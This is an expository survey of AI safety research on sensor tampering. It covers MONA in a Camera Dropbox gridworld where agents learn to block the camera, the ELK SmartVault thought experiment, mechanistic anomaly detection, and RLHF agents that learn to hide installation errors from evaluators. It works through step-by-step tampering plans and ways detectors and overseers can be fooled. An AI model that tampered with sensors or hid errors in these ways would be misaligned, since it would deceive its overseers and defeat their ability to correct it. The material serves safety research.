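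Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, keep myopic optimisation and far-sighted approval but drop the independent query. They describe decoupled approval as similar to their method but dependent on stronger assumptions. They also tested a related way of generating approval, in which a frozen model finishes the task after the agent's action and the final result serves as the rating. In a simulated loan office, the agent was supposed to remove an applicant's nationality from a summary. Instead, it learned to convey the nationality through the summary's tone, and the frozen model's decisions came to depend on that signal. The reward hacking returned because the agent's ratings still depended on what happened after it acted, even though it was no longer coordinating with its own future actions.

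## Camera Dropbox: an agent that can block the camera watching it

MONA, short for "myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval", is a training method designed to prevent multi-step reward hacking. Farquhar and colleagues tested it in Camera Dropbox, a gridworld where an agent pushes boxes into a hole and a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent can get two boxes into the hole instead of one if it first pushes a box in front of the camera. Blocking the camera takes time and brings no immediate reward, so whether it is worthwhile depends on how far ahead the agent plans.

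### The board and the camera

The board is a four-by-four grid with the hole in the bottom left corner. The camera sits just outside the board, at the right-hand end of the bottom row, and points along that row towards the hole. The agent moves one cell at a time and pushes a box by walking into it. It gets a reward of 1 for each box that enters the hole and loses 0.01 for each move. An episode lasts at most 50 moves. The designers want only one box in the hole. To check for this, they also compute an ideal reward, hidden from the agent, that adds 1 for the first box and subtracts 1 for each further box.

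The camera works as an off switch and has no other effect on the reward. The agent earns its point for a box whether or not the camera sees it, and blocking the view gives the agent time to deliver another. Blocking the view is still sensor tampering, because while a box blocks the camera, the image stays the same whether the hole is empty or full.

Armstrong (2015) introduced the idea in *A toy model of the control problem* as an example that people could analyse without words like "autonomy" or "consciousness". A robot has six blocks, and its programmer wants one of them in a hole. Each block in the hole has only a 0.99 chance of triggering the robot's reward. One block therefore triggers the reward with probability 0.99, two with probability 0.9999, and six with near certainty, so the robot gains slightly by delivering them all. A second program watches through a camera and switches the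 robot off when it detects a block in the hole. The robot's best plan is to obstruct the camera with one block, deliver the other five, and then deliver the one obstructing the camera.

Some readers objected that the robot's reward was wrong, and that the programmer should have penalised extra blocks. One suggested switching the robot off whenever something obstructs the camera. Either change would also work in Camera Dropbox, but only if the designer knew that extra boxes or a blocked view were a problem. MONA is meant to remove the incentive even when nobody has anticipated the behaviour.

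### An honest plan and a blocking plan

The following made-up starting position shows how the planning horizon matters. Assume that boxes block the camera's view but the agent doesn't.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | | | | |
| Third row | | Agent | Box B | |
| Second row | | Box A | | |
| Bottom row | Hole | | | (camera looks left from here) |

The honest plan takes four moves. The agent pushes box A down into the bottom row, steps right, steps down, and pushes A left into the hole. The camera detects the box there and ends the episode. The agent's return is $1 - 4 \times 0.01 = 0.96$.

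The blocking plan takes 14 moves:

1. The agent steps up and then right, so that it stands above box B (moves 1–2).
2. It pushes B down two cells into the bottom row, where B blocks the camera (moves 3–4).
3. It pushes A left, walks round to stand above it, and pushes it down into the hole (moves 5–8). The camera sees only B, so the episode continues.
4. It walks round to the right of B and pushes it left twice, into the hole (moves 9–14).

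The camera detects the second box going in, but the agent has already earned both points. Its return is $2 - 14 \times 0.01 = 1.86$. Leaving aside the movement penalty, the ideal reward is 1 for the honest plan and 0 for the blocking plan.

An agent with a horizon of $M$ counts only the rewards from its next $M$ moves. From the starting position, the two plans are worth:

| Horizon $M$ | Honest plan | Blocking plan |
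|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| 4 | 0.96 | −0.04 |
| 8 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| 13 | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| 14 or more | 0.96 | 1.86 |

With a horizon between 4 and 13, the agent foresees at most one delivery under either plan, and the honest plan is quicker. From 14 on, it also foresees the second delivery, which gives it a strong reason to block the camera. Below 4, it foresees no delivery, so every move looks equally bad and the agent has no reason to tamper or to do the task.

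Armstrong later programmed a version of the original world, described in *Toy model of the AI control problem*, and found similar stages. With a planning depth of 3, the robot crashed itself to avoid losing more reward. At depth 6, it delivered one box and the camera switched it off. It first blocked the camera at depth 17, which let it deliver two boxes, and by depth 20 it was delivering all of them.

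### Foresight from an overseer

MONA uses the shortest possible horizon and gets the missing foresight from an overseer. In state $s$, the agent chooses the action $a$ that maximises

$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action helps with the rest of the task. Later rewards and later approval don't count.

In Camera Dropbox, a program acts as the overseer. It solves the game for the ideal reward and uses the value of the position after each move as the approval. In the example, pushing A down leaves the ideal policy three moves from finishing, a position worth 0.97. The agent subtracts the penalty for moving and scores the push at 0.96. Any other first move leaves the ideal policy five moves from finishing and scores 0.94, so the agent pushes A down. By repeating this comparison, it completes the four-move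 plan without looking past its next move.

Farquhar and colleagues use a causal influence diagram to show how a MONA agent differs from an ordinary one. For an ordinary agent, chains of arrows run from the present action through later states to later rewards, and the agent tries to maximise all of those rewards. For a MONA agent, the only chains that matter lead to the present reward and the present approval, so it has no incentive to control later states, even if it has learned how to block a camera.

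Decoupled approval is also myopic, but it rates an action drawn independently of the one the agent takes. MONA rates the action the agent took, which leaves the agent an incentive to tamper with the rating. REALab's coupled approval agents had the same incentive and sometimes tampered. The Camera Dropbox experiments do not test this weakness because the approval is computed outside the board, where no box can reach it.

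### When tampering comes back

MONA does not prevent tampering that earns reward within one step. Suppose a MONA agent starts at the last move of the blocking plan, with one box already in the hole and the other a single push away. That push earns a point immediately. Under the ideal reward, no other move leads to a position worth more than 0, so approval can't outweigh the point. The agent therefore delivers the unwanted box, even though it would have had no incentive to set up this position itself.

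The designer decides what counts as one step, and a large enough step could contain the whole blocking plan. Farquhar and colleagues advise making steps safely smaller than the smallest one that could do unacceptable harm. They acknowledge that this limit might be severe and hard to estimate for a strongly superhuman system.

Tampering also returns if the overseer approves of the blocking moves. To show that MONA can in principle match ordinary training, the paper proves that a MONA agent acts optimally for the environment's reward if approval equals the value of the best policy under that reward. But in Camera Dropbox, the best policy for the observed reward blocks the camera, so an overseer who calculated approval from that reward would guide a one-step agent through the entire blocking plan. The method is safe here because the overseer's approval comes from the ideal reward.

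Approval that depends on real outcomes can bring tampering back in a less obvious way. Farquhar and colleagues rank possible sources of approval by how much they depend on those outcomes. At the safe end, the overseer predicts whether an action would help if they had to finish the task themselves. At the other end, the overseer lets the agent play out the whole episode and then rates the action by the total reward, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

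It can be hard to tell which sources of approval are safe. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues listed prediction markets as acceptable in a post announcing the paper. A follow-up post in April warned that a human who relied on a highly accurate predictor, such as a prediction market, would reintroduce the incentive for multi-step hacking. In Camera Dropbox, traders betting on the agent's observed reward would bid up the moves that block the camera, and an overseer who trusted the price would approve those moves without knowing why they were valuable.

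Finally, myopic training does not guarantee a myopic agent. An agent that must predict what a far-sighted overseer will approve of may do best by working out long-term consequences itself. If it also has its own goals, it could use that ability to pursue them. The January post accepts this as a reasonable concern and credits it largely to discussions such as Richard Ngo's essay *Arguments Against Myopic Training*. MONA removes a reason for training to reinforce multi-step tampering, but the agent might still develop a motive to tamper in some other way.

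### Varying the horizon and the approval

For the main experiment, Farquhar and colleagues used value iteration, which works backwards from future rewards. Each round lets the agent account for rewards one move further ahead, so stopping after $M$ rounds gives it a horizon of $M$ moves. They varied $M$ from 1 to the full 50 moves. With accurate approval, the one-step agent did not learn to tamper, but agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera.

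They then added random noise to the approval. With more noise, agents needed a longer horizon to do the task well. This may be because the best first move in the example scores only 0.02 more than the others, so noise with a standard deviation of 0.9, one of the levels they tested, can easily reverse the ranking. Even with a lot of noise, agents with some intermediate horizons still performed well without any tampering.

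Agents without approval also needed a longer horizon to deliver a box. They avoided tampering better than agents with very noisy approval, which fits the paper's account that the method gets its safety from the short horizon and its competence from approval.

These results suggest that some horizons are long enough for the agent to do the task but too short for it to tamper. To see what determines the upper end of this range, the researchers built a version with four semi-transparent boxes and varied whether it took one, two or three of them to block the camera. The more boxes the agent needed, the longer its horizon could be without leading it to tamper. On larger boards, both the task and the tampering took longer, but the overall pattern was the same.

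A designer who doesn't know the shortest way to tamper can't calculate the longest safe horizon, so the paper recommends a conservative guess. A longer horizon also doesn't always improve performance. In a small decision problem from the paper, a one-step agent earns the maximum return of 91, while a two-step agent takes a different path and ends with −91.

### Unlearning the blocking plan

Value iteration examines every position on the board, which is impossible in most real tasks. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison with PPO, which trains a neural network by trial and error, and averaged ten runs of each method. Ordinary PPO learned to block the camera, and MONA learned to deliver one box.

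The paper shows these results as curves. The final rates appear in an independent study by Heath (2026), *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, which took them from the data released with the original code:

| Behaviour at the end of training | Ordinary PPO | PPO with MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Tampers and delivers more than one box | 91.5% | 0.0% |
| Delivers one box as intended | 7.7% | 99.9% |
| Fails | 0.7% | 0.1% |

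We can't tell from this comparison alone whether the MONA agents rejected the blocking plan or never came across it. REALab's reward learner also left its registers alone when they were too far away to find. Farquhar and colleagues had seen something similar in one of their two language-model environments, where an agent writes tests and then code to pass them. In early versions, the model tried to cheat so rarely that even ordinary reinforcement learning produced safe behaviour.

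To separate the two explanations, they started PPO from a policy that always blocked the camera. Under MONA, the agent stopped tampering and learned to deliver one box, in about as many steps as it had needed when starting from scratch. They ran this three times with similar results. This is the most convincing of the Camera Dropbox experiments, because the agent had already fully learned the tampering plan and had only to keep using it.

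### Replacing the perfect overseer

In these experiments, approval came from a complete solution to the task, sometimes with noise added. Heath studies what happens when the overseer has to learn what to approve of.

Heath repackaged the released code and reran the value-iteration experiment. Heath also confirmed the PPO comparison from the released data, without repeating the full training. For the new experiments, Heath trained two simple classifiers on sampled moves, one to estimate the probability of intended behaviour and the other to estimate the probability of tampering. The approval for a move was the first estimate minus the second.

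None of the agents trained on learned approval showed strong tampering. The best of them never tampered, but it usually failed at the task. It delivered one box as intended in 11.9 per cent of episodes, compared with 99.9 per cent for MONA with perfect approval.

The best agent trained for 1,536 steps, roughly 30 full-length episodes, whereas the original runs lasted about a million steps. The result therefore does not show that learned approval reduces ability by 88 percentage points. A fair comparison would give both kinds of approval the same amount of training. Most of Heath's results also come from single runs, and results can vary considerably between runs.

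The absence of tampering is weak evidence for the same reason. Blocking the camera requires pushing two boxes into the hole in the right order, and this agent could rarely push in even one. Heath acknowledges that the classifiers may have been too weak for the agent to learn anything from, and that longer training could produce either a competent agent or one that tampers.

Another difficulty with the design is that training a classifier to recognise tampering requires examples of tampering. MONA's main attraction is that the overseer only needs to judge whether each step looks useful, not to recognise tampering. An overseer trained only on ordinary work would test that claim better.

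### The cost of a short horizon

Even with a good overseer, MONA will usually earn less total observed reward than ordinary reinforcement learning, which maximises it. The reward lost in Camera Dropbox came from tampering, so losing it did no harm, but in other tasks MONA could lose reward from good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. A human overseer would probably not have approved of the move, so an agent trained with MONA would have struggled to learn it.

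In theory, the performance MONA can lose is limited. If approval reflects the value that an expert could obtain from each position, a MONA agent that optimises perfectly does at least as well as the expert, because it can choose a better action at each step. MONA could therefore outperform imitation, but this assumes that the expert's value estimates are accurate.

Readers of the January post questioned whether the method would work on ordinary computer tasks. One worried that agents would learn actions that impressed their judges but accomplished nothing. One of the paper's authors replied with a restaurant booking example. An inattentive overseer might approve of a click on "Menu", but would then approve of going back and clicking "Book", so the agent would be somewhat inefficient but still useful. This is plausible for honest mistakes by a weak agent, but less reassuring for an agent skilled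 enough to make a bad step look good, because MONA still gives it a reason to do so.

Another objection was that companies would already be using the method if it worked well. The reply was that MONA often lowers observed reward, and that there was too little serious reward hacking at the time to justify the loss. The paper also advised against training current systems with it. That reasoning has weakened since language models began cheating on programming tests, but the size of the loss in reward is still unknown. The team also said that it had not tested MONA on tasks chosen without regard to reward hacking, and that most of its members had moved on to other work. No such test seems to have followed.

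Some indirect evidence comes from *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026), which compares language-model agents before and after ordinary training on multi-step tasks. The training mainly made the agents better at recovering from errors and keeping long tasks going, and did not improve the quality of every step. An agent might learn these abilities from the eventual results of its actions, which MONA withholds. An overseer could teach some of them by approving sensible recoveries, as in the restaurant example, but would have to recognise a good recovery before seeing whether it worked.

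## The SmartVault: a human who judges from a camera that may have been altered

In Camera Dropbox, the overseer was a program that could read the position of every box, so a blocked camera never misled it. A human overseer would have had only the camera's picture. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, described a human in that position in a thought experiment in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), by Christiano, Cotra and Xu. An AI guards a diamond, and some of its plans would leave the camera showing the diamond after it is gone.

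### A plan that looks good on camera

The SmartVault is a building full of sensors and machinery for protecting a diamond from thieves. The machinery is too complicated for the diamond's owner to operate, so an AI runs it. The AI's core is a predictor, a neural network that takes the latest camera footage and a proposed sequence of actions and outputs a predicted video of what the camera will record next. People watch such videos and judge whether the outcome looks good. A second network learns to imitate their judgments, and the system searches for actions whose predicted video gets a high rating.

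Many action sequences are too intricate for a person to follow. One of them might let a thief take the diamond and leave the lens facing a screen that shows the diamond on its pedestal. The predicted video looks the same as the video for a plan that stops the thief, so the person gives both plans the same rating and the search does not favor the one that protects the diamond. The kitchen robot's photograph worked the same way, except that a classifier judged it instead of a person.

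The owner could install more cameras, some watching the others. Christiano and colleagues think this is sensible but don't want to rely on it. Enough sensors might defeat the security system's current tampering plans but fail against more sophisticated ones, so the owner would have to keep improving the sensors to stay ahead of their own security system.

Christiano and colleagues look to the predictor for help. To predict correctly that the camera will still show a diamond after the theft, the predictor must represent, in some form, the screen in front of the camera. Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of training a model to report facts that its predictions depend on but its output doesn't show. Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of what a model knows, but roughly, they count it as knowing a fact if some feature of its computation tracks the fact and improves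 its predictions. They also limit the problem to plain questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Hibbard's proposal to fix the delusion box by rewarding an agent according to its own beliefs depends on solving the same problem.

### Two reporters with the same training score

The obvious approach is to add a reporter, a second output that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions about it. People can train the reporter on easy cases, where they are sure what happened. For example, a weak AI could run the vault, because any tampering it attempted would be clumsy enough to see.

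At least two kinds of reporter would do well in this training. A direct translator finds the predictor's internal representation of the diamond's location and puts it into human terms. A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from watching the predicted video.

| What happens in the vault | Is the diamond there? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody breaks in | Yes | "Yes" | "Yes" |
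| A thief takes it and leaves an obvious fake | No | "No" | "No" |
| A thief takes it and leaves a perfect fake | No | "No" | "Yes" |

The training data contains only cases like the first two rows, because people cannot label cases like the third correctly. Both reporters therefore get the same score, and the data does not determine which one training will produce. If training produces the human simulator, the system will again favour any plan that fools a person.

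Mistakes in the labels make the problem worse, because training would then favour the human simulator. If people mislabel one case in a hundred because the video misled them, a perfect simulator reproduces those mistakes and matches every label, while a perfect direct translator matches only 99 per cent. Christiano and colleagues mostly set label errors aside, because the difficulty they describe remains even when every label is correct.

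For the sake of argument, they suppose that the predictor and the human reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a set of variables joined by arrows showing which depend on which, with probabilities attached. The human's net might have one variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "in the vault" and "in the robber's bag". The predictor's might have a variable for every point in space, recording what is there. A direct translator would search those points for the diamond and set the human's variable to match. A training method meant to work for every predictor has to work for this one, even though real networks are messier.

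### Fixes and counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues test ideas with a game in which a builder proposes a training method and a breaker tries to describe a possible world where that method produces a bad reporter. One coherent counterexample defeats a proposal, however unlikely the world it describes.

One way to get better labels is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool a second person who is watching, and then label the outcome. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred flaws that a person might think of, and the operator exploits number 9. The observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds nothing wrong and concludes the diamond is safe, but the operator knows it isn't. A reporter that imitates the observer gets this case wrong, while a direct translator gets it right.

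The breaker replies with a reporter that simulates a more thorough human who checks all hundred flaws. This reporter matches the operator's label whenever the predictor has detected the trick, so the direct translator no longer has an advantage. But the reporter still fails if the vault's AI corrupts the camera's memory through a property of transistors that no human understands. AI assistants could teach people more physics before the labelling starts, but training a network may uncover useful regularities with far less effort than it takes to explain them, in which case the predictor would still use regularities that the people labelling its data don't understand.

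Another proposal keeps the labels unchanged and penalises reporters that use a lot of computation. This should favour a direct translator, which can reuse work the predictor has already done, over a human simulator, which has to reconstruct everything a person would infer from the video. However, the human's model of the world has a fixed size, so simulating it may take about the same amount of computation however large the predictor becomes. Translation can become slower as the predictor grows, because the reporter may have to check billions of variables to answer a question about one diamond. For a large enough predictor, the simulator would be faster. Christiano and colleagues consider this counterexample less conclusive than the others, since a training set with sufficiently hard inferences might restore the translator's advantage.

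Another proposal is to penalise a reporter for reading the late stages of the predictor's computation, which contain the finished video. A direct translator needs only the earlier stage where the predictor works out where the diamond is. The breaker imagines a robber who rigs the camera first and will take the diamond only if nobody can ever find out. Once the camera is rigged, people will certainly believe the diamond is safe, but it may or may not be stolen. A reporter that stops as soon as it can tell what people will believe can therefore answer from an earlier stage than a direct translator.

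Every proposal failed in the game. Christiano still put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at about 50 per cent, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25 per cent. The game shows how a method could fail, but not how often it would. Training on easy questions might produce direct translators in most real networks, and only experiments can show whether it does.

### Asking whether the reason is normal

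By late 2022, the Alignment Research Center had turned to an approach that doesn't require the model to answer questions. In *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, Christiano proposes checking whether the diamond appears on camera for the normal reason. Researchers start with cases in which the diamond really did stay in the vault, and look for an explanation, in terms of the predictor's internal workings, of why it so often predicts a steady picture of a diamond. When a new plan also leads to such a picture, they check whether the same explanation accounts for it, and treat the plan as suspect if it doesn't.

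Suppose the predictor models light and atoms. The picture is normally steady because light reflects off an arrangement of atoms that barely changes. If a thief swaps in a replica between two frames of video, the picture stays steady because the thief copied the diamond's appearance. If the thief puts a screen over the lens, the camera no longer receives light from the pedestal. The original explanation fails in both cases, and detecting this doesn't require anyone to have anticipated the trick or labeled an example of it. This method looks for unusual processing of an input, even one that seems ordinary, whereas ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs.

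The hardest part is defining an explanation precisely enough for a computer to check. The Alignment Research Center's *Finding gliders in the game of life* uses a toy example from the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules, on which a small pattern called a glider travels diagonally. Two sensors lie 50 cells apart along a diagonal, and the second fires exactly 200 steps after the first. Usually, one glider has passed both sensors, but two separate gliders could produce the same readings by coincidence. The paper estimates how often these readings should occur. An argument that includes gliders gives about 0.004 per cent of time steps, far more than a naive estimate. The Center hopes that an argument that accounts for this frequency can also identify which occurrences were caused by a single glider.

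This method could also raise false alarms. If nobody tried to rob the vault in the training cases, a trap that stops a thief is a new reason for the diamond to appear on camera, and the method might flag it along with the screen. Rejecting everything the method flags would limit the vault to familiar defenses, which aren't much use against a new kind of thief.

Christiano suggested adding a second sensor, a pressure plate under the diamond. Normally the camera and the plate agree because both respond to the diamond, and this is still true if a trap has saved it. If a thief rigs the camera and puts a weight on the plate, the readings agree only because the thief arranged both. The method would therefore accept new ways of keeping the diamond safe, as long as the sensors still agreed because of the diamond. Whether this works depends on how an "explanation" is defined. The Center did not have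 a definition and had put the idea aside until it did.

### Primes and impostors

Anomaly detection of this kind assumes that an efficient procedure can tell one mechanism from another. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* examines this assumption with an example from number theory.

The Fermat test checks whether a number $n$ is prime. It picks a smaller number $a$ and passes $n$ if

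$$a^n \equiv a \pmod n,$$

meaning that $a^n$ and $a$ leave the same remainder when divided by $n$. Every prime passes. Most composite numbers fail for some choice of $a$, but a few, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every choice. The smallest is 561, which is $3 \times 11 \times 17$. It passes because 2, 10 and 16, which are one less than each of its factors, all happen to divide 560.

Suppose someone defines a prime as any number that passes the Fermat test, and has a computer search for a prime with some further property. If that property is rare among primes but common among composite numbers, the search may well return a Carmichael number, which is a composite that passes the test. In the vault, the steady picture of a diamond corresponds to passing the test, a safe diamond to a prime, and tampering to a Carmichael number. The harder the AI searches for plans that produce the picture,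 the more likely it is to find one that does so by tampering.

Mathematicians can show that 561 is not prime with a stronger test. Dividing $2^{140}$ by 561 leaves a remainder of 67, and dividing $67^2$ by 561 leaves 1. If 561 were prime, the only remainders whose squares leave 1 would be 1 and 560. But the Fermat test doesn't automatically lead to the stronger test, and people used it long before they had the stronger one. Likewise, a predictor might learn something that responds to both safe diamonds and tampering without learning any way to tell them apart.

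Christiano knew of no counterexample to the claim that two clearly different mechanisms can always be told apart efficiently. He still gave only about a 20 per cent chance that some precise version of the claim is true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. The lack of counterexamples is weak evidence, partly because it is hard to define "clearly different mechanisms" well enough to look for one.

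If the claim is false and no efficient procedure recognises tampering, then no training method can produce a direct translator, and examining the network's inner workings wouldn't help either. It would even be doubtful whether the predictor knew about the tampering in any useful sense. The fallback would be to secure the sensors until altering them is harder than protecting the diamond, or at least too hard to happen without deliberate planning, which might be easier to recognise.

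### Experiments with quirky models

Researchers have so far studied the easier problem of whether a detector can notice when a language model switches to a different way of producing answers. They train "quirky" models that behave normally when one name appears in the prompt and abnormally when another does. The anomaly detector learns from trusted examples of normal behaviour and must flag the abnormal cases.

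With only one name for each kind of behaviour, a detector could succeed by noticing an unfamiliar word. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, therefore replaced each name with a set of names, and used different names for normal behaviour in the trusted data and the test. Detection became harder on some datasets. In 2025, the group published *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, which tests many internal features and scoring rules. Some detectors separated normal from abnormal cases very well on some tasks, but none was reliable on all of them.

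These detectors mostly measure how unusual a model's internal activity is. They don't check an explanation of the kind Christiano wanted, so their results neither confirm nor refute his proposal. The researchers also planted the abnormal behaviour themselves, which may make it easier to find than tampering that a model has worked out for itself. Other researchers have built datasets of tampered measurements, including one with a diamond in a simulated vault. As of late 2026, nobody seems to have proved that mechanisms can always be told apart, or to have built a detector with a general guarantee.

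### Rewarding a hidden error

The SmartVault is a thought experiment about future systems, but many current systems already learn from people who see only part of what happened. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of attempts at a task, and training favours whatever they prefer. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out what this training rewards when the evaluators have a limited view.

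Let $G(s)$ be the true value of a sequence of events $s$, and let $O(s)$ be what the evaluator observes of it. The evaluator gives each possible sequence $s'$ a probability $B(s' \mid O(s))$ and judges by the average:

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid O(s))\, G(s').$$

$G_{\text{obs}}$ measures how good the events look. Lang and colleagues assume that each sequence of events always produces the same observations, and that evaluators choose the better-looking attempt more reliably when the apparent difference is larger. Given unlimited comparisons, standard RLHF then favours the policy with the highest average $G_{\text{obs}}$, regardless of its average $G$.

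The overestimation error of a sequence is the amount by which it looks better than it is:

$$E^+(s) = \max\big(0,\; G_{\text{obs}}(s) - G(s)\big).$$

A policy shows deceptive inflation if its average overestimation error and its average apparent value are both higher than those of a reference policy, here the policy that is truly best. The definition doesn't depend on intentions, so a policy can meet it without having any internal representation of the evaluator.

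In their main example, an agent installs drivers for a graphics chip and then tries to install CUDA, the software that lets programs run on the chip. The evaluator reads a log. The agent can run the installation normally or add a short instruction that discards error messages. If the log shows only the driver installation, the evaluator can't tell whether the agent stopped there or hid a failed CUDA installation. Suppose the CUDA installation succeeds half the time, the evaluator considers these two explanations equally likely, and a hidden failure is worth 1 less than an open one.

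| Outcome after the drivers | True value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|
| CUDA installs, with or without the instruction | 11 | 11 |
| Installation fails, error shown | −4 | −4 |
| Installation fails, error hidden | −5 | −2 |
| Agent stops without trying | 1 | −2 |

A silent log has an apparent value of −2, the average of −5 and 1. An agent that shows errors has a true and apparent average of $(11-4)/2 = 3.5$. An agent that hides them has a true average of 3 but an apparent average of 4.5, so training selects the agent that hides errors. Its average overestimation error is 1.5, compared with 0 for the agent that shows them.

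Discarding the message is sensor tampering, because the log now looks the same whether the installation failed or never ran. The evaluator reasoned correctly and reported their judgment honestly.

More suspicion would change the result. If $p$ is the probability that a silent log hides a failure and $r$ is the extra penalty for hiding one, a silent log looks worth $1 - p(5+r)$. This beats the −4 for an open failure whenever

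$$p < \frac{5}{5+r}.$$

With $r = 1$, training favours openness only if the evaluator is more than 83 per cent sure that silence means a hidden failure. If they mind hidden failures no more than open ones, training won't favour openness however uncertain they are about what silence means.

An evaluator's suspicion can also distort training. Suppose the installation succeeds only one time in ten, so the best policy is to stop after the drivers and collect a reward of 1. An evaluator who is 90 per cent sure that silence hides a failure rates stopping at −4.4. Trying the installation with errors shown averages −2.5, and the evaluator rates it correctly, so training favours the attempt even though stopping is better. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, where an agent does worse to avoid being underrated. They prove that if RLHF selects a policy that isn't truly best and wouldn't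 have selected the truly best one, the selected policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

They also tested a correction that builds the evaluator's limited view into the training. It led to the best policy in three of four simulated cases, but failed in the one described above. A successful installation produces the same log with or without the instruction to discard errors, so nobody can tell from the feedback whether people value the two outcomes differently. The correction also requires an exact model of what the evaluator believes on seeing each log, which nobody has for real people.

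### When a helpful assistant hides things

The agent's objective rewarded appearances, which could explain the hidden errors. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) examines whether an assistant would ever obscure what the human sees even if it had exactly the human's goals. In an assistance game, the human and the assistant receive the same reward, but only the human knows what it depends on. "Partially observable" means that each may see only part of the situation.

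An action counts as interference if another action would have had the same effects on the world and the same immediate reward while giving the human strictly more information. One observation is less informative than another if someone could produce it from the other, perhaps with some added randomness, without knowing the true state. For example, a list with some entries removed at random is less informative than the full list.

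A good assistant often reveals errors in this setting. Suppose an assistant installs CUDA on a machine where logging is off, and the installation works half the time. The human can run an experiment, which yields 1 if CUDA works and −2 if it doesn't, or do nothing and get 0. Without a log, running the experiment yields −0.5 on average, so the human does nothing. With a log, the human runs it only when the installation worked and gets 0.5 on average. The best assistant therefore turns logging on. Lang and colleagues' agent, by contrast, hid its errors because it learned from the apparent value of its work.

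But in some games, every best pair of strategies requires interference. Suppose a human asks for a list of ten versions of CUDA and will pick one that appears to be available. The assistant can see which versions are compatible with the rest of the software, but the human can't, and the assistant can't tell them. It can only leave the list as it is or remove entries. The best assistant removes every incompatible version, so the human succeeds by choosing any version still shown.

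Emmons and colleagues prove that this need disappears if the assistant has no private information, or if it can freely send the human any amount of information. In either case, at least one best pair of strategies avoids interference, although others may include it. They doubt that the second condition fully holds in practice, because messages take time to read and people can misunderstand them.

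A human who knows the assistant's whole strategy, including that it removes exactly the incompatible versions, learns more from the short list than from the full one. Emmons and colleagues therefore define interference for whole strategies as well, and prove that some optimal pair of strategies always avoids it at that level. They don't call the behaviour deception, because a human who knows the assistant's strategy can form accurate probabilities about the world even when the assistant interferes. Lang and colleagues similarly show that apparent and true average value are equal if the evaluator reasons perfectly and knows the exact policy.

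These guarantees assume that the human plays their part perfectly. If they don't, the assistant has two further reasons to interfere, and both apply even to strategies as a whole. The first is to discover what the human wants. For example, a human is choosing between two computers for a job, and both have ordinary processors. The assistant will later choose a computer for another job and needs to know whether the human prefers graphics chips, so it makes one machine appear to have a graphics chip and watches which one the human picks. The false display can reduce the human's utility by at most 1 on the first job, and the assistant can then secure 10 on the second.

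The human could in principle signal the preference through an agreed code, such as picking the first machine to mean "graphics chips", but people don't normally choose computers that way. Interference is unnecessary if the human uses such a code or the two can communicate freely in both directions.

The other reason is that people make more mistakes when decisions are close. Suppose a command has two options, one worth 0 and the other worth either 1 or 7 with equal probability. The full manual shows which option is better and by how much. A short summary shows only which is better, so its expected value is 4. In a standard model of imperfect choice, the human picks an option worth $u$ over one worth 0 with probability $e^u/(e^u+1)$:

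| What the assistant shows | The choice the human faces | Chance of choosing correctly | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full manual | 1 against 0, or 7 against 0 | 73% or 99.9% | 3.86 |
| Summary | 4 against 0 | 98% | 3.93 |

The summary is slightly better, even though the assistant knows nothing that the human couldn't have learned from the manual. A human who always chose the better option would lose nothing by reading the manual, so this incentive comes entirely from human error.

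Interference also destroys information. In a simulation, a human chose among five products, and the assistant could hide some of them. Each product's value depended partly on a quality only the human could see and partly on one the assistant might see. When the assistant had no private information and the human chose reasonably well, each additional hidden product lowered the average result. The more the assistant knew, the more products it could usefully hide, up to a limit.

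Altered observations alone therefore don't prove that an assistant has the wrong aims, but they are evidence of it, and the strength of that evidence depends on the circumstances. If an assistant removes entries from a list when it could easily have added a note, the most innocent explanation no longer applies. The theorems also assume that the assistant shares the human's goals. Nobody can verify this for a real system, and an assistant with other goals could remove the same entries.

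A human who found out about the shortened list or the summary would probably still want it, but the SmartVault's owner would reject the plan behind the screen if they knew about it. To apply this test, someone has to find out what the assistant hid, which is the problem ELK was meant to solve.

Emmons and colleagues suggest designing assistants that disclose when they interfere and let users override the interference. Users would keep most of the benefit of a shortened list, since those who trust the assistant can leave the other versions hidden. In the example with the two computers, if the assistant told the human that the graphics chip is imaginary, the false display would become an ordinary question about preferences, and the assistant would no longer need to interfere.

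## Four datasets for detecting tampered measurements

The SmartVault thought experiment shows how a detector could learn to report what people would believe instead of what happened, but not how often this would occur in practice. To find out, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues built four datasets of written cases at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and described them in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023). Each case has several yes-or-no measurements of an outcome. When all are positive, a detector must judge whether the outcome really occurred.

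### Trusted and untrusted cases

A case consists of a text $x$, measurements $m_1, \dots, m_k$ that are each true or false, and a truth value $y$ that records whether the outcome occurred. In the trusted set, the situations are simple enough for people to rule out tampering, so every measurement equals $y$. The untrusted set covers more varied and harder situations, and its measurements may be wrong. When all the measurements are positive, Roger and colleagues call the case a real positive if the outcome occurred and a fake positive if it did not.

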